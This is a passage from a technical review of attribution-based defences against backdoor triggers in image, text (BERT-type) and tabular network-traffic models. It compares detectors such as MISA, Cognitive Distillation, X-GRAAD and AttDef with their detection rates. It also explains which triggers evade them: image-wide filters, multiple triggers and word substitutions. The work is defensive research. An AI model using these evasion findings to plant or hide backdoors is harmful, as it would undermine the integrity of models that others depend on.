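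For each image, the detector computes a DeepSHAP map for the predicted label. The background is a black image, except for the road signs, where it comes from clean signs. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the maps of at least 8,000 clean images, then classifies the new map as normal or unusual. If the map is unusual, the detector runs a transplant test, copying every feature whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean into 100 clean images with other labels. If at least half of them switch to the label predicted for the suspect image, the detector raises an alarm. The features can be pixels or the outputs of a layer inside the network.

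With both kinds of feature available, the results were:

| Dataset | True positives, fixed trigger | False positives, fixed trigger | True positives, varying trigger | False positives, varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.8% | 0.5% | 96.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.6% | 27.7% | 98.5% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 15.0% | 100.0% | 14.4% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 18.7% | 99.9% | 19.1% |
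| **Average** | **96.6%** | **15.5%** | **98.7%** | **13.8%** |

The overall AUROC was 0.96. The older detector STRIP blends the suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. It caught 26% to 88% of poisoned images with fixed triggers, depending on the dataset, but at its usual threshold it flagged no more than 3% of clean images. The two detectors' standard settings therefore balance missed triggers and false alarms differently, but STRIP also did worse when the researchers varied both thresholds.

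A false positive rate of 15.5% would make the detector hard to use. If one image in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 0.6% of the alarms would be genuine. Checking a prediction also takes about 91 times as long as making it.

In the study's four models without a backdoor, the detector flagged 14.7% of clean images, almost the same rate as in the backdoored models. A defender therefore cannot tell from this rate whether a model has a backdoor.

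### How much the attribution map contributes

The detector can clear an image at either of two steps, the SVM or the transplant test that follows it. Kiourti and colleagues removed each step in turn. Without the transplant test, the SVM flagged about 99% of poisoned images and 71% of clean ones.

The 71% false-alarm rate comes largely from the SVM parameter ν, which caps the share of clean training maps that may fall outside the boundary. The researchers set it to 0.7 because a high value helped detect filters and smooth triggers, and they relied on the transplant test to remove the extra false alarms. A lower setting would have flagged fewer clean images but missed more triggers.

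This makes the ablation a poor guide to how well the maps alone separate the two kinds of image. A single point on the curve, at 71% false positives and 99% true positives, is compatible with an AUROC anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.99, even if the curve is concave. The overall AUROC of 0.96 doesn't show how well the maps alone perform either, because its curve comes from varying the share of images that must switch label in the transplant test.

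Removing the SVM instead changed little. On 23 road-sign models, the results were:

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and transplant test | 97.8% | 12.7% |
| Transplant test alone | 99.4% | 19.1% |

Among clean images, the SVM seems hardly better than chance at clearing the ones that would fail the transplant test. If it cleared 30% of clean images at random, the false positive rate would fall from 19.1% to 13.4%, close to the measured 12.7%. The SVM is far from random on poisoned images, though, since fewer than 2% of them escape detection because of it.

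In the CIFAR-10 models, when the features were pixels, the SVM flagged every image, clean or poisoned, so only the transplant test separated the two. The detector still caught 96.9% of the poisoned images in a representative set of models, with no false alarms.

The attributions add information that the raw images lack. An SVM trained on pixel values flagged only 43% to 66% of the poisoned images but every clean one. An SVM trained on the pixels' attributions flagged at least 97% of the poisoned images and 47% to 100% of the clean ones, depending on the dataset. Still, MISA is mainly evidence that the features with the highest attributions tend to include the trigger, which the transplant test relies on. It is much weaker evidence that a score computed from the attribution map alone, such as its concentration, would distinguish poisoned images from clean ones.

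### Trigger size and shape

The results with pixels as features are the most relevant to a test of input attributions. The next table compares them with the results when the detector can also use the network's internal layers. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Trigger | Pixels only | With intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 93.6% / 2.9% | 99.4% / 12.1% |
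| 5 × 5 patch | 85.1% / 2.4% | 96.9% / 12.7% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 74.3% / 2.2% | 94.0% / 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% / 2.9% | 89.1% / 13.7% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% / 1.6% | 97.6% / 13.4% |
| Noise | 85.4% / 5.3% | 89.3% / 21.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% / 0.6% | 94.0% / 15.4% |
| Smooth pattern | 0.0% / 0.0% | 98.8% / 9.3% |
| No backdoor | – / 2.8% | – / 14.7% |

The decline from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 patches fits the override game, in which a wider trigger spreads its attribution over more features. Part of the decline probably comes from the transplant test's cut-off, because some of a large trigger's pixels fall below it and the detector then pastes an incomplete trigger.

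The cut-off also limits how much of a picture the detector can copy. At most a fifth of the values in any list can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean (Cantelli's inequality). If a trigger covers more than a fifth of the pixels and they share all the attribution equally, none of them exceeds the cut-off and the detector copies nothing. That could explain the failures on filters and smooth patterns, but coverage can't be the only factor. Noise also covers the entire image, yet the detector caught it 85% of the time from pixels alone, evidently because part of the noise was enough to force the label.

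Patches in the centre were harder to find than patches near the edge, which overlap less with the main object. Kiourti and colleagues attribute much of the effect of position on grey triggers to the black background. This is a milder case of the black sticker disappearing on a black background.

Applying the test to intermediate layers almost completely restores its ability to detect filters and smooth patterns. An image-wide change in colour may affect only a few units in some layer, so those units stand out even though no pixel does. However, the players in the game are then units rather than parts of the input, and the false alarm rate in models without a backdoor rises from 2.8% to 14.7%.

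The defender must also know which layer to use. On 23 road-sign models, layer 12 caught 98.9% of poisoned images and flagged 16.0% of clean ones. Layer 1 flagged 39.1% of clean images, and layer 20 caught only 0.2% of poisoned ones. The published algorithm scans the layers in order and flags an image as soon as any layer does. Scanning all of these layers would therefore flag at least 39% of clean images, so the lower rates reported elsewhere in the paper presumably come from selected layers. A defender without poisoned images would have trouble choosing those layers.

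### The smallest mask that preserves the output

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, measured sufficient subsets instead of Shapley values. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with a random colour δ. The masked image is

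x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · δ,

and the method looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m).

The first term is the change in the model's output, which can be its logits or its internal features. The second penalises large masks, and the third, the total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The detection score is the sum of the mask values after 100 optimisation steps, and an unusually low score counts as suspicious. Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets has a similar aim but removes whole features one at a time.

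The replacement colour changes at every step, so no trigger can blend into it for long. When Huang and colleagues used black instead, the masks kept the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger and dropped the black ones.

The experiments covered twelve attacks, eleven of them on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned. Averaged over fourteen combinations of attack and dataset, the version that preserves logits had an AUROC of 0.965 on training images and 0.949 on test images. The best of five older detectors averaged 0.846 and 0.825 on the combinations where it ran. Detection remained effective at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, with a slight drop for four attacks at the higher rates.

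These averages hide large differences between networks. The square patch is the simplest trigger in the study and ought to be the easiest to find. In all five CIFAR-10 networks it had an attack success rate of 100%, but the test images separated as follows:

| Network | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 100% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 100% | 14.5% |
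| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 15.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.96 | 94.6% | 15.5% |
| PreActResNet-101 | 0.78 | 44.0% | 14.7% |

The trigger, the data and the poisoning rate were the same in every row. A compact trigger that always works therefore does not guarantee an unusually small mask, and a defender with only clean images could not tell beforehand which row their network resembles.

The false positive rates result mostly from the threshold, which the researchers set one standard deviation below the average clean score. About 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Even with 5% of the images poisoned, the average precision over all thresholds was 0.72 on the test sets, compared with an AUROC of 0.949.

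More surprisingly, the masks were also small for the eight CIFAR-10 attacks that alter the whole picture. The AUROC on test images was 0.97 for the Nashville Instagram filter and 0.89 for the smooth trigger. The study concludes that the network learns only part of such a trigger, because the link between trigger and label is simpler than anything it must learn about real objects.

To check this, Huang and colleagues poisoned new training sets with reduced triggers. They kept the trigger only where the mask exceeded 0.05, about 40% of the image, and restored the clean pixels elsewhere. The attacks worked nearly as well as before, and three of them improved slightly. The test images still carried the full triggers, so the experiment shows that 40% of a trigger is enough to plant the backdoor, but not that it is enough to activate it.

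Small masks are not peculiar to planted triggers, either, since the researchers also used them to find biases in a dataset of celebrity faces.

### Why the studies disagree about filters

MISA missed nearly every Instagram filter and smooth trigger when applied to the pixels alone. Cognitive Distillation separated such images from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.9 or better. It did not compare its method with MISA, so no experiment shows how the two perform on the same models. Several differences between them could explain the gap.

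A filter may be redundant. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the backdoor responds whenever any 100 of them carry the filter. If no other evidence affects the output, the pixels are interchangeable and have equal Shapley values. The effective number of features is then 1,024, the least concentrated result possible. But any 100 pixels are sufficient, so a search for the smallest mask can return one such group and discard the rest. This is equivalent to the earlier game with many copies of a trigger. MISA's transplant test would copy nothing because no pixel stands out from the mean.

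The two methods also put the retained pixels in different surroundings. Cognitive Distillation fills the rest of the image with a plain colour, which gives the model little evidence for any other label. MISA pastes the pixels into a clean photograph of something else, so they have to outweigh the evidence in that photograph. A weak fragment of a filter could pass the first test and fail the second. The fragment also includes part of the original picture, because a filter can't be cut out of an image as a sticker can.

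A mask with a small total value can still cover many pixels. The 40% of the image that exceeded the 0.05 cut-off comes to about 410 pixels on CIFAR-10. If each had a mask value of 0.1, the values would sum to 41, the same as for 41 pixels with a value of 1. Huang and colleagues describe the masks for image-wide triggers as small in magnitude and scattered, whereas a concentration score is meant to detect large values on a few pixels.

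MISA's failure is more relevant than Cognitive Distillation's result to a test that scores pixel Shapley values. It is still indirect evidence, because MISA's detection rates also depend on the SVM and the transplant test. Cognitive Distillation's results suggest that image-wide triggers are detectable, but with a different measurement.

### Whether attributions find the trigger

The transplant test needs attributions that point to the right pixels. Results on one road-sign model with a square trigger suggest that whether they do depends heavily on the attribution method. Kiourti and colleagues replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, and left out the SVM. The true positive rate fell from 100% to 70.7%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 4.3%.

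*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark that uses backdoors to grade attribution methods because researchers know exactly where the trigger is. BackX replaces a poisoned image's highest-attribution pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If the attribution method is good, a few replacements should disable the trigger. The benchmark also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the method ranks among the highest.

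BackX covers nine methods, none of which computes Shapley values. Yang and colleagues left out SHAP because they consider feature-removal methods unreliable and computationally demanding. They also left out DeepLIFT, whose layer-by-layer rules DeepSHAP builds on, because it violates axioms they regard as basic. Integrated gradients is the method in the benchmark most closely related to Shapley values.

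Methods that score individual pixels generally located the trigger better than coarse heat maps did. Plain gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration-based methods did best on the road signs. The integration-based methods were also more consistent across datasets. Both kinds located triggers better when they explained logits instead of probabilities, possibly because a backdoored model's probability for the target label is close to 1, where the gradient nearly vanishes.

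Using absolute instead of signed attributions consistently helped the gradient methods, but the benefit to the integration methods varied with image brightness. A concentration score always uses absolute values, so this choice could affect it similarly.

Yang and colleagues blended a watermark into the images at strengths from 10% to 100% and found that trigger recall did not improve as the watermark became more visible. Even at 10%, the watermark had an attack success rate of 99.3% on CIFAR-10. The recall result is encouraging for defenders who worry about faint triggers, but it also suggests that obvious triggers may not be easy to locate.

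An attribution method can also locate a trigger without concentrating attribution on it. Suppose each of 100 trigger pixels has an attribution of 1.01 and each of 900 other pixels has 1.00. The top 100 pixels match the trigger exactly, so trigger recall is perfect, but the trigger has only 10.1% of the total attribution. BackX therefore supports the transplant test more than a concentration threshold. It also explains the attacker's chosen target label and compares images with known triggers, whereas a defender has neither the clean original nor the trigger's size.

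### Sparseness as a sign of a backdoored model

An early detector, *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), scored how sparse an explanation is, but to test whether a model had a backdoor rather than whether an input contained a trigger. Huang et al. assumed that a defender has no poisoned images. For each possible label, they computed the gradient of its raw score with respect to the pixels of clean images and kept only positive contributions. They expected the resulting heat map for the attacker's target label to be unusual even when the image didn't contain the trigger.

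They scored three properties of each map. Sparseness was the sum of its absolute values, smoothness measured how little neighbouring pixels differed, and persistence measured how little the map changed from one clean image to another. A label was suspect if its score lay more than two median absolute deviations below the median for all labels. For one road-sign model with a target label of 20, the results were:

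| Score | Anomaly index | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 1.73 | None |
| Smoothness | 1.36 | None |
| Persistence | 2.90 | 20, 26 and 12 |
| All three combined | 4.03 | 20 |

Sparseness alone did not detect the backdoor. Persistence detected it but also flagged two unaffected labels, and combining the two measures removed those false positives. The combined score was tested on patches of up to 14 × 14 pixels, which all gave an index above 3, and on a translucent pattern over the whole image, which gave 2.24. The model without a backdoor scored 1.34. The comparison included only one clean road-sign model, so the false positive rate is unknown.

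Sparseness failed here, but this is weak evidence about concentration, because the sum of absolute values doesn't measure it. One pixel with a gradient of 10 has the same sum as 100 pixels with gradients of 0.1. Doubling every gradient doubles the score but leaves each pixel's share unchanged. A fair test of concentration would first divide each pixel's absolute gradient by the total, as in the effective number, but NeuronInspect did not try this.

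### Newer attacks and larger models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers and attacks that are now several years old. The clearest recent re-evaluation tests CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an attacker can backdoor such a model by poisoning only 0.01% of its training data, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10%.

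The paper's authors include all four developers of Cognitive Distillation, so it is partly a test of their own method. They found that simple outlier detectors could outperform it. One of these measures how far an image's internal representation lies from its k-th nearest neighbour. Detectors that compare this distance with the same distance for the neighbours performed even better, because poisoned images lay in unusually sparse regions. These detectors do not attribute the prediction to any part of the image.

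The mask is also slow. It takes 100 optimisation steps per image, so a million images require 100 million steps. The local outlier detectors cleaned a dataset of that scale in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Attribution may still be worth computing for a single suspicious image, where it offers a candidate trigger to inspect, but faster methods now exist for screening training data.

Low poisoning rates also reduce the accuracy of some detectors that decide whether a whole model has a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that when the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, UNICORN's detection accuracy dropped from 95% to 54% and BTI-DBF's from 100% to 72%. Neither method uses attributions, so these results may not apply to detectors that do. MISA's experiments suggest a similar effect on attributions, since more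 poison raised the trigger's attribution in some models. In BackX, however, trigger recall changed little between poisoning rates of 0.1% and 10%. Nobody has yet measured how the concentration of Shapley values changes over that range.

Detector performance also depends on the type of attack in newer models. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) compares detectors for vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other models to use. All the detectors did well against two established attacks, BadEncoder and Drupe, but their results differed on more complex ones.

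In *BackdoorIDS*, the backdoor worked on 89.5% of the poisoned images that the detector caught but only 49.0% of those it missed, so about half of the misses were harmless. The same problem affects any detector that relies on the model's response. If a trigger doesn't change the output, its attribution need not be large, and a true positive rate calculated over all images with triggers will include that image as a miss if the detector doesn't flag it.

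## Measured separation in text and tabular models

Text and tables should suit the concentration test better than images do. A trigger word is one or two players among a few dozen, and a planted value in a table usually occupies one column, whereas even a small sticker covers many pixels. In the published experiments, trigger words and planted values stand out, sometimes almost perfectly. However, most of these experiments measured attention or gradients rather than Shapley values, and many of the triggers were odd enough to notice without attribution.

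### Attention on trigger words

BERT and similar language models process text in layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights that set how much information it draws from each token in the text, and these weights add up to 1. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) first described how a trigger changes the weights in a backdoored model. Lyu's *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on 1,375 BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. About half had a backdoor. The triggers were single characters, neutral words such as "entirely", or phrases of two or three words.

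Many heads focus on a single token, meaning that most tokens in the text give it their largest weight. In a clean review, that token may be an emotional word such as "brilliant", a separator (a comma, a full stop or one of the markers that BERT adds), or some other word. When Lyu added the trigger, some of these heads shifted their focus to the trigger. The table gives the share of models in which at least one head did so, as a range over four datasets.

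| Original focus | Backdoored models | Models without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional word | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Separator | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Other word | 81–91% | 12–28% |

In the heads that shifted on IMDb film reviews, the average weight on the trigger was between 0.39 and 0.67 in backdoored models and at most 0.03 in models without a backdoor.

However, attention also concentrates on single tokens in clean text. On clean IMDb reviews, a backdoored model had an average of 47 heads that focused on a separator, and only 14 of them moved to the trigger when it was added. Detecting this shift requires comparing a clean review with the same review containing the trigger, but a defender sees only one version. Lyu's detector, AttenTD, therefore judges models instead of inputs. It inserts candidate words into 80 clean sentences and checks whether any word draws the heads' attention. Its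 accuracy was between 94% and 97%, but the triggers and the 5,486 candidate words came from the same published lexicon, so the trigger was probably among the candidates.

Attention also differs greatly from a Shapley value because it describes how a head mixes information, not how much the output would change without a token. When Lyu disabled all the heads that had shifted, accuracy on poisoned IMDb reviews rose by 31 percentage points. The backdoors had worked on about 97% of those reviews, so the models still misclassified roughly two-thirds of them. The shifted heads therefore account for only part of the trigger's effect.

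A second measure in the dissertation is closer to a Shapley value. It multiplies each attention weight by the output's average sensitivity to that weight as the head's weights rise from zero to their actual values. This is a form of integrated gradients, but its players are links between tokens inside one head. The trigger stood out here too. On IMDb, its average values were 0.11 to 0.14 in backdoored models and at most 0.02 in the other models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the input tokens themselves. In its one example with a word trigger, "cf", the attribution concentrated on that word. This did not happen in the paper's main attack, whose trigger is not a word.

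### A score from attention and gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, turn this behaviour into a detector for individual texts, called X-GRAAD. It works in three steps:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads and layers, and add up the weight that each token receives. Subtract the mean over all tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the network. Divide the length of this gradient by the mean length over all tokens.
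3. Multiply the two results for each token. The largest product is the score of the text.

This is a concentration score, although its ingredients are not Shapley values. Each of the n tokens distributes a total weight of 1, so the mean weight received is always exactly 1. If a token has a share a of all the attention and a share g of the total gradient length, its score is

(na − 1) · ng.

A clean word with three times the average on both measures gets a score of (3 − 1) × 3 = 6, whatever the length of the text. A trigger with 20% of the total on both measures has twice the average in a text of ten tokens, which gives a score of 2, and ten times the average in a text of 50, which gives a score of 90. If triggers take a roughly fixed share, they should be easier to find in longer texts, as with the effective number of features.

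The score is still far from a Shapley value, because the gradient measures only the effect of a very small change to a token and X-GRAAD uses no coalitions or background values.

Das and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so it should flag about 5% of them. If a text exceeds the threshold, the program changes one or two characters in its highest-scoring token and classifies the text again. The main results give the clean accuracy and attack success rate after this repair, but no true positive rate. The attack success rate still limits how many working triggers the test can have missed. A poisoned text that activates the backdoor and goes undetected keeps the attacker's label, so a remaining attack success rate of 3% means that at most 3% of poisoned texts did both.

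The main experiments combined three attacks with three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full reviews (IMDb) and news items sorted by topic (AG News). The attacks were BadNets, RIPPLES, which builds the backdoor into the weights of a pre-trained model, and LWS, which learns to substitute words. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data for BadNets and LWS and 50% for RIPPLES. Each row of the table covers nine combinations of attack and dataset.

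| Model | Threshold percentile | Attack success rate after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95th | 0% in all nine |
| DistilBERT | 95th | 0–9.0% |
| ALBERT | 65th | 0–20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 95th | 0–26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 95th | 2.1–48.5% |

On BERT, the test flagged every poisoned text on which the backdoor worked, and changing one or two characters in the suspicious token disabled every trigger. Clean accuracy stayed above 90%. False alarms did little harm here, because a slightly misspelled word rarely changes the label of a clean text. They would be a bigger problem if a person had to review each one.

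The weakest result in the main experiments was for ALBERT on SST-2 with word substitution. The attack success rate remained at 20.1% despite a looser threshold, at the 65th percentile, which should flag about 35% of clean texts. Clean accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 91% to 92% under the other defences. Das and colleagues explain that ALBERT reuses one attention layer throughout the network, which makes its scores lower and less spread out. But a percentile adjusts automatically to lower scores, so if the 95th percentile doesn't work, the more likely reason is that the scores of clean and poisoned texts overlap. A defender without poisoned texts would not know that ALBERT needed a different setting.

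The paper equates the 65th percentile with roughly one standard deviation above the mean, but in a normal distribution that point is the 84th percentile. The loss of clean accuracy is also hard to explain, because clean accuracy rose when the researchers lowered the threshold and so altered more texts. They suggest that the alterations moved poisoned texts towards their correct labels, but poisoned texts don't count towards clean accuracy.

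DeBERTa had the worst result, a remaining attack success rate of 48.5% for BadNets on AG News. ONION, an older defence, reduced that rate to 3.9% on the same task by deleting words that made the text less fluent, as measured by a separate language model. The trigger was therefore easy to recognise as an odd word even where attention and gradients didn't reliably expose it. As with the square patch in image classifiers, the same kind of trigger can separate perfectly in one network and poorly in another.

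### Rare words, phrases and unchanged labels

Most of the triggers in these tests were rare strings such as "cf", "mn" and "tq". These strings almost never occur in clean training texts, so the model learns little about them except the backdoor. Their attention and gradient values are therefore probably more extreme than those of ordinary words.

Das and colleagues also tried three phrases as triggers on BERT. The defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.2% for "the silver quill", from 100% to 5.8% for "a crimson echo" and from 83% to 2.2% for "james bond". The score peaked on one word in each phrase ("quill", "crimson" and "bond"). If the backdoor needed every word, the words would have equal Shapley values in the override game. But a phrase can act as a one-feature trigger, because one rare word can predict the attacker's label as well as the whole phrase does, and nothing in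 training requires the model to use the other words.

Another experiment left the labels of the poisoned training texts unchanged. With 20% of the SST-2 training data poisoned, the word "cf" still produced a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%, which X-GRAAD reduced to 1.2%. This result is for texts given to the trained model, so it does not show that the score would find the poisoned training texts, whose other words also support the label.

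### An attribution defence with a second model

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, which scores tokens by layer-wise relevance propagation. Relevance propagation passes the predicted class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. DeepSHAP also works layer by layer but, unlike relevance propagation, compares the input with a background. AttDef masks every token whose attribution exceeds a threshold, then runs the model again on the masked text.

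Li and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training texts in one class and tested BERT on SST-2, AG News, IMDb and OLID, a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language. Some triggers were words of low, medium or high frequency, and one was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." The researchers lowered the attribution threshold until masking reduced accuracy on clean validation texts by two percentage points.

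Attribution alone lowered accuracy too much on short clean texts. On SST-2, where texts average 19 words, AttDef reduced clean accuracy by 7.4 points because it masked words that the model needed. AttDef therefore uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise replaced words, as a first filter. Only texts in which ELECTRA flags at least one word go on to the attribution step. This cut the loss on SST-2 to 1.8 points. It also allowed a lower attribution threshold within the same two-point limit on accuracy loss, which exposed more triggers on some datasets.

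ELECTRA is not an accurate detector by itself. It flagged 24% of clean texts from SST-2, 42% from AG News, 74% from OLID and 93% from IMDb's long film reviews, and sent the flagged texts to the attribution step.

Even with the filter, AttDef reduced the attack success rate by an average of only 48.3 percentage points, from nearly 100%. The attacks were harder than most of those in the X-GRAAD tests, since some used common words such as "with" and "about". But AttDef also did worse when both studies used the same five rare strings to backdoor BERT on SST-2, leaving an attack success rate of 28%, compared with 0% for X-GRAAD. The two defences use different thresholds and repairs as well as different attribution scores, so the gap can't be put down to the scores alone.

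Detection was harder when a text contained several triggers. On OLID, AttDef reduced the attack success rate by 60.7 points when each tweet contained one trigger, but by only 24.4 points when it contained three. If any one of the three is enough, the attribution is split among them, and the defence fails unless it masks them all. Li and colleagues mainly blame unreliable attribution scores for rare tokens, because AttDef worked better against several triggers on AG News and IMDb. Still, the number of triggers mattered on OLID, since nothing else changed between the two tests.

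AttDef lowered the success rate of LWS, the word-substitution attack, by only 2.7 points from 92.3%, whereas Das and colleagues report 0% remaining for the same attack, model and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that the substituted words fit their context too well. That would explain why ELECTRA does not flag them, but attribution does not depend on how natural a word looks. The two studies may also have used different versions of the attack, since Das and colleagues name rare strings as the triggers for all three of their attacks.

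When the defender has access to the poisoned training data, AttDef lists words that repeatedly have high attribution in texts with the same label. It then masks these words wherever they appear, along with any other high-attribution words it finds in the new text. The average reduction in attack success rose to 80.0 points, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On average, the list included 65% of the trigger tokens, but only 16% of its entries were triggers.

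The results also depend on the model. In a test with TextCNN, an older and simpler text classifier, masking reduced clean accuracy by 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that TextCNN's predictions on clean texts often depend on a single word.

### Shapley values on backdoored text

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the concentration of Shapley values directly on text or tables. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) has the closest measurement on text. It proposes a faster attribution method and uses estimated Shapley values as a baseline. Wang and Jia deleted the 10% of words with the highest attributions and counted how often the predicted label changed. If a few words hold most of the attribution and decide the output, deleting them should change the label.

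Their measurements can also serve as a crude detector that flags a text whenever its label changes. The first two columns of figures then give the detector's true and false positive rates. Because the detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, its AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and 1 minus the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Label changes, backdoor attack | Label changes, no attack | AUROC |
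|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 38.0% | 32.0% | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 52.0% | 30.0% | 0.61 |
| AG News | 72.5% | 15.0% | 0.79 |

On SST-2, this test would be barely better than chance. Deleting 20% of the words instead gives AUROCs of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.76, so the percentage of words deleted makes little difference.

The Shapley values ranked most trigger words highly in short texts. Among successful attacks, the five words with the highest attributions included about 90% of the trigger words on SST-2, 87% on AG News and 49% on IMDb. Clean texts were part of the problem, because a one-sentence film review may depend on one or two words even without a trigger. The precision and recall figures also imply that each poisoned text contained three trigger words. Deleting 10% of a 19-word sentence removes only about two words, so at least one trigger word often remains and may keep the attacker's label in place.

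These figures are still indirect. Wang and Jia counted label changes in an ensemble, which takes a majority vote over 1,000 copies of the text with 80% of the words masked in each. Shapley values for the ensemble would have taken too long to compute, so they computed them on a single BERT classifier instead. The mismatch could weaken the link between high attributions and label changes. Deletion also tests whether the top words are necessary for the label, while a concentration score measures how unequal the attributions are.

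Most of this evidence comes from models the size of BERT. Liu and Zou (2026) compared detectors on larger models in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, but included none based on attributions. They asked two seven-billion-parameter language models for a label and a short rationale, then measured how closely the rationale's wording matched the input, treating weak overlap as suspicious. At a target false positive rate of 5%, this score beat every other detector against attackers who had not planned for it. The defender needs only the model's written answers, whereas X-GRAAD needs its gradients and attention weights. Shapley values can also be estimated from answers alone, but this takes many queries per text instead of one.

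### A planted value in network traffic

The clearest experiment on tabular data is the intrusion-detection study by Høyheim and colleagues. Their neural network classifies records of network connections (flows) as benign or malicious. It has 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The researchers put a trigger in 1% of the data, split equally between benign and malicious flows, and relabelled the triggered malicious flows as benign.

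The trigger was an unusual value of the time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Each flow's record includes the highest and lowest time-to-live of its packets. The highest value was always between 62 and 64 in the original data, and the first trigger set it to 66. The backdoored model recognised 91.3% of malicious flows without the trigger but only 5.2% with it.

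To find the trigger, the researchers computed each feature's contribution as

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in flow i, and βᵢⱼ is the gradient of the network's logit with respect to that value. They took all the flows that the model labelled benign, compressed their lists of contributions into fewer dimensions, and ran a clustering program that groups similar flows. They then compared the average contributions in each smaller cluster with those in the largest, which they assumed to represent normal predictions. The features that differed most were candidates for the trigger.

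With one planted feature, the program found two clusters. All 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster had the trigger, compared with three of the 38,642 flows in the larger one. The highest time-to-live was the feature that differed most between the clusters.

In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest time-to-live to 61. This backdoor was even more effective, since the model detected none of the malicious flows that carried the trigger. But the separation was worse. The smaller cluster contained 3,143 triggered flows and no clean ones, while 430 triggered flows, or 12%, were in the larger cluster.

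Høyheim and colleagues note that each planted feature contributed less when there were two, and that their approach may therefore be weaker against wider triggers. A possible reason is that the program compares flows by the angle between their lists of contributions, which depends on the relative sizes of the contributions but not on their overall size. Suppose a trigger contributes 3 through one feature, and the contributions of all other features have a combined length of 2 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The cosine similarity between this flow and a pure trigger is 0.83. If the trigger instead contributes 1.5 through each of two features, the similarity falls to 0.73, so the flow looks more like ordinary traffic even though the trigger's total contribution is the same.

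The clusters depend on which features contribute, not on how concentrated the contributions are, so two flows with equally concentrated contributions belong to different clusters if different features dominate. The method needs enough triggered flows to form a cluster but, unlike the concentration test, it does not need a set of clean examples.

Gradient times input can also differ greatly from a Shapley value. Suppose one unit adds w · max(0, t − 65) to the "benign" score, where t is the time-to-live. The unit adds w at t = 66 and nothing at a clean background value of 64, so the Shapley value of the time-to-live is w. The gradient at t = 66 is also w, but gradient times input is 66w. The difference of −65w comes from the constant term, which gradient times input assigns to no feature. Rescaling the column would change the factor of 66 but would not generally make the two measures agree.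 A planted value can therefore look far more dominant under gradient times input than under Shapley values.

The choice of value function would also matter. On clean flows in the second experiment, the values 62, 63 and 64 each occur as often in the lowest time-to-live column as in the highest time-to-live column. Since a flow's lowest value cannot exceed its highest, the two columns must be identical on those flows. A conditional value function could then assign credit to both columns even if the model used only one, as Mohseni and colleagues proved for malware features.

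The trigger was also easy to find without attribution. No clean flow had a maximum time-to-live above 64, so a check for values outside the normal range would have caught every triggered flow in both experiments. A harder test would use a trigger made of ordinary values in an unusual combination.

Attributions averaged over a dataset are less informative than those for single inputs. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that planting a backdoor in one feature left the ranking of feature importance mostly unchanged. A trigger that appears in very few rows has little effect on the average. In some of these attacks, the trigger feature was already the most important one before poisoning, so even a high attribution on a single row might look normal.

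To confirm that the backdoor worked through the time-to-live feature, Høyheim and colleagues removed the weights that carried this feature into the network when the trigger was present. The model's accuracy on malicious flows with the one-feature trigger rose from 5.2% to 90.9%, and its accuracy on clean malicious flows fell by less than half a point. The result does not show how the model came to depend on the feature.

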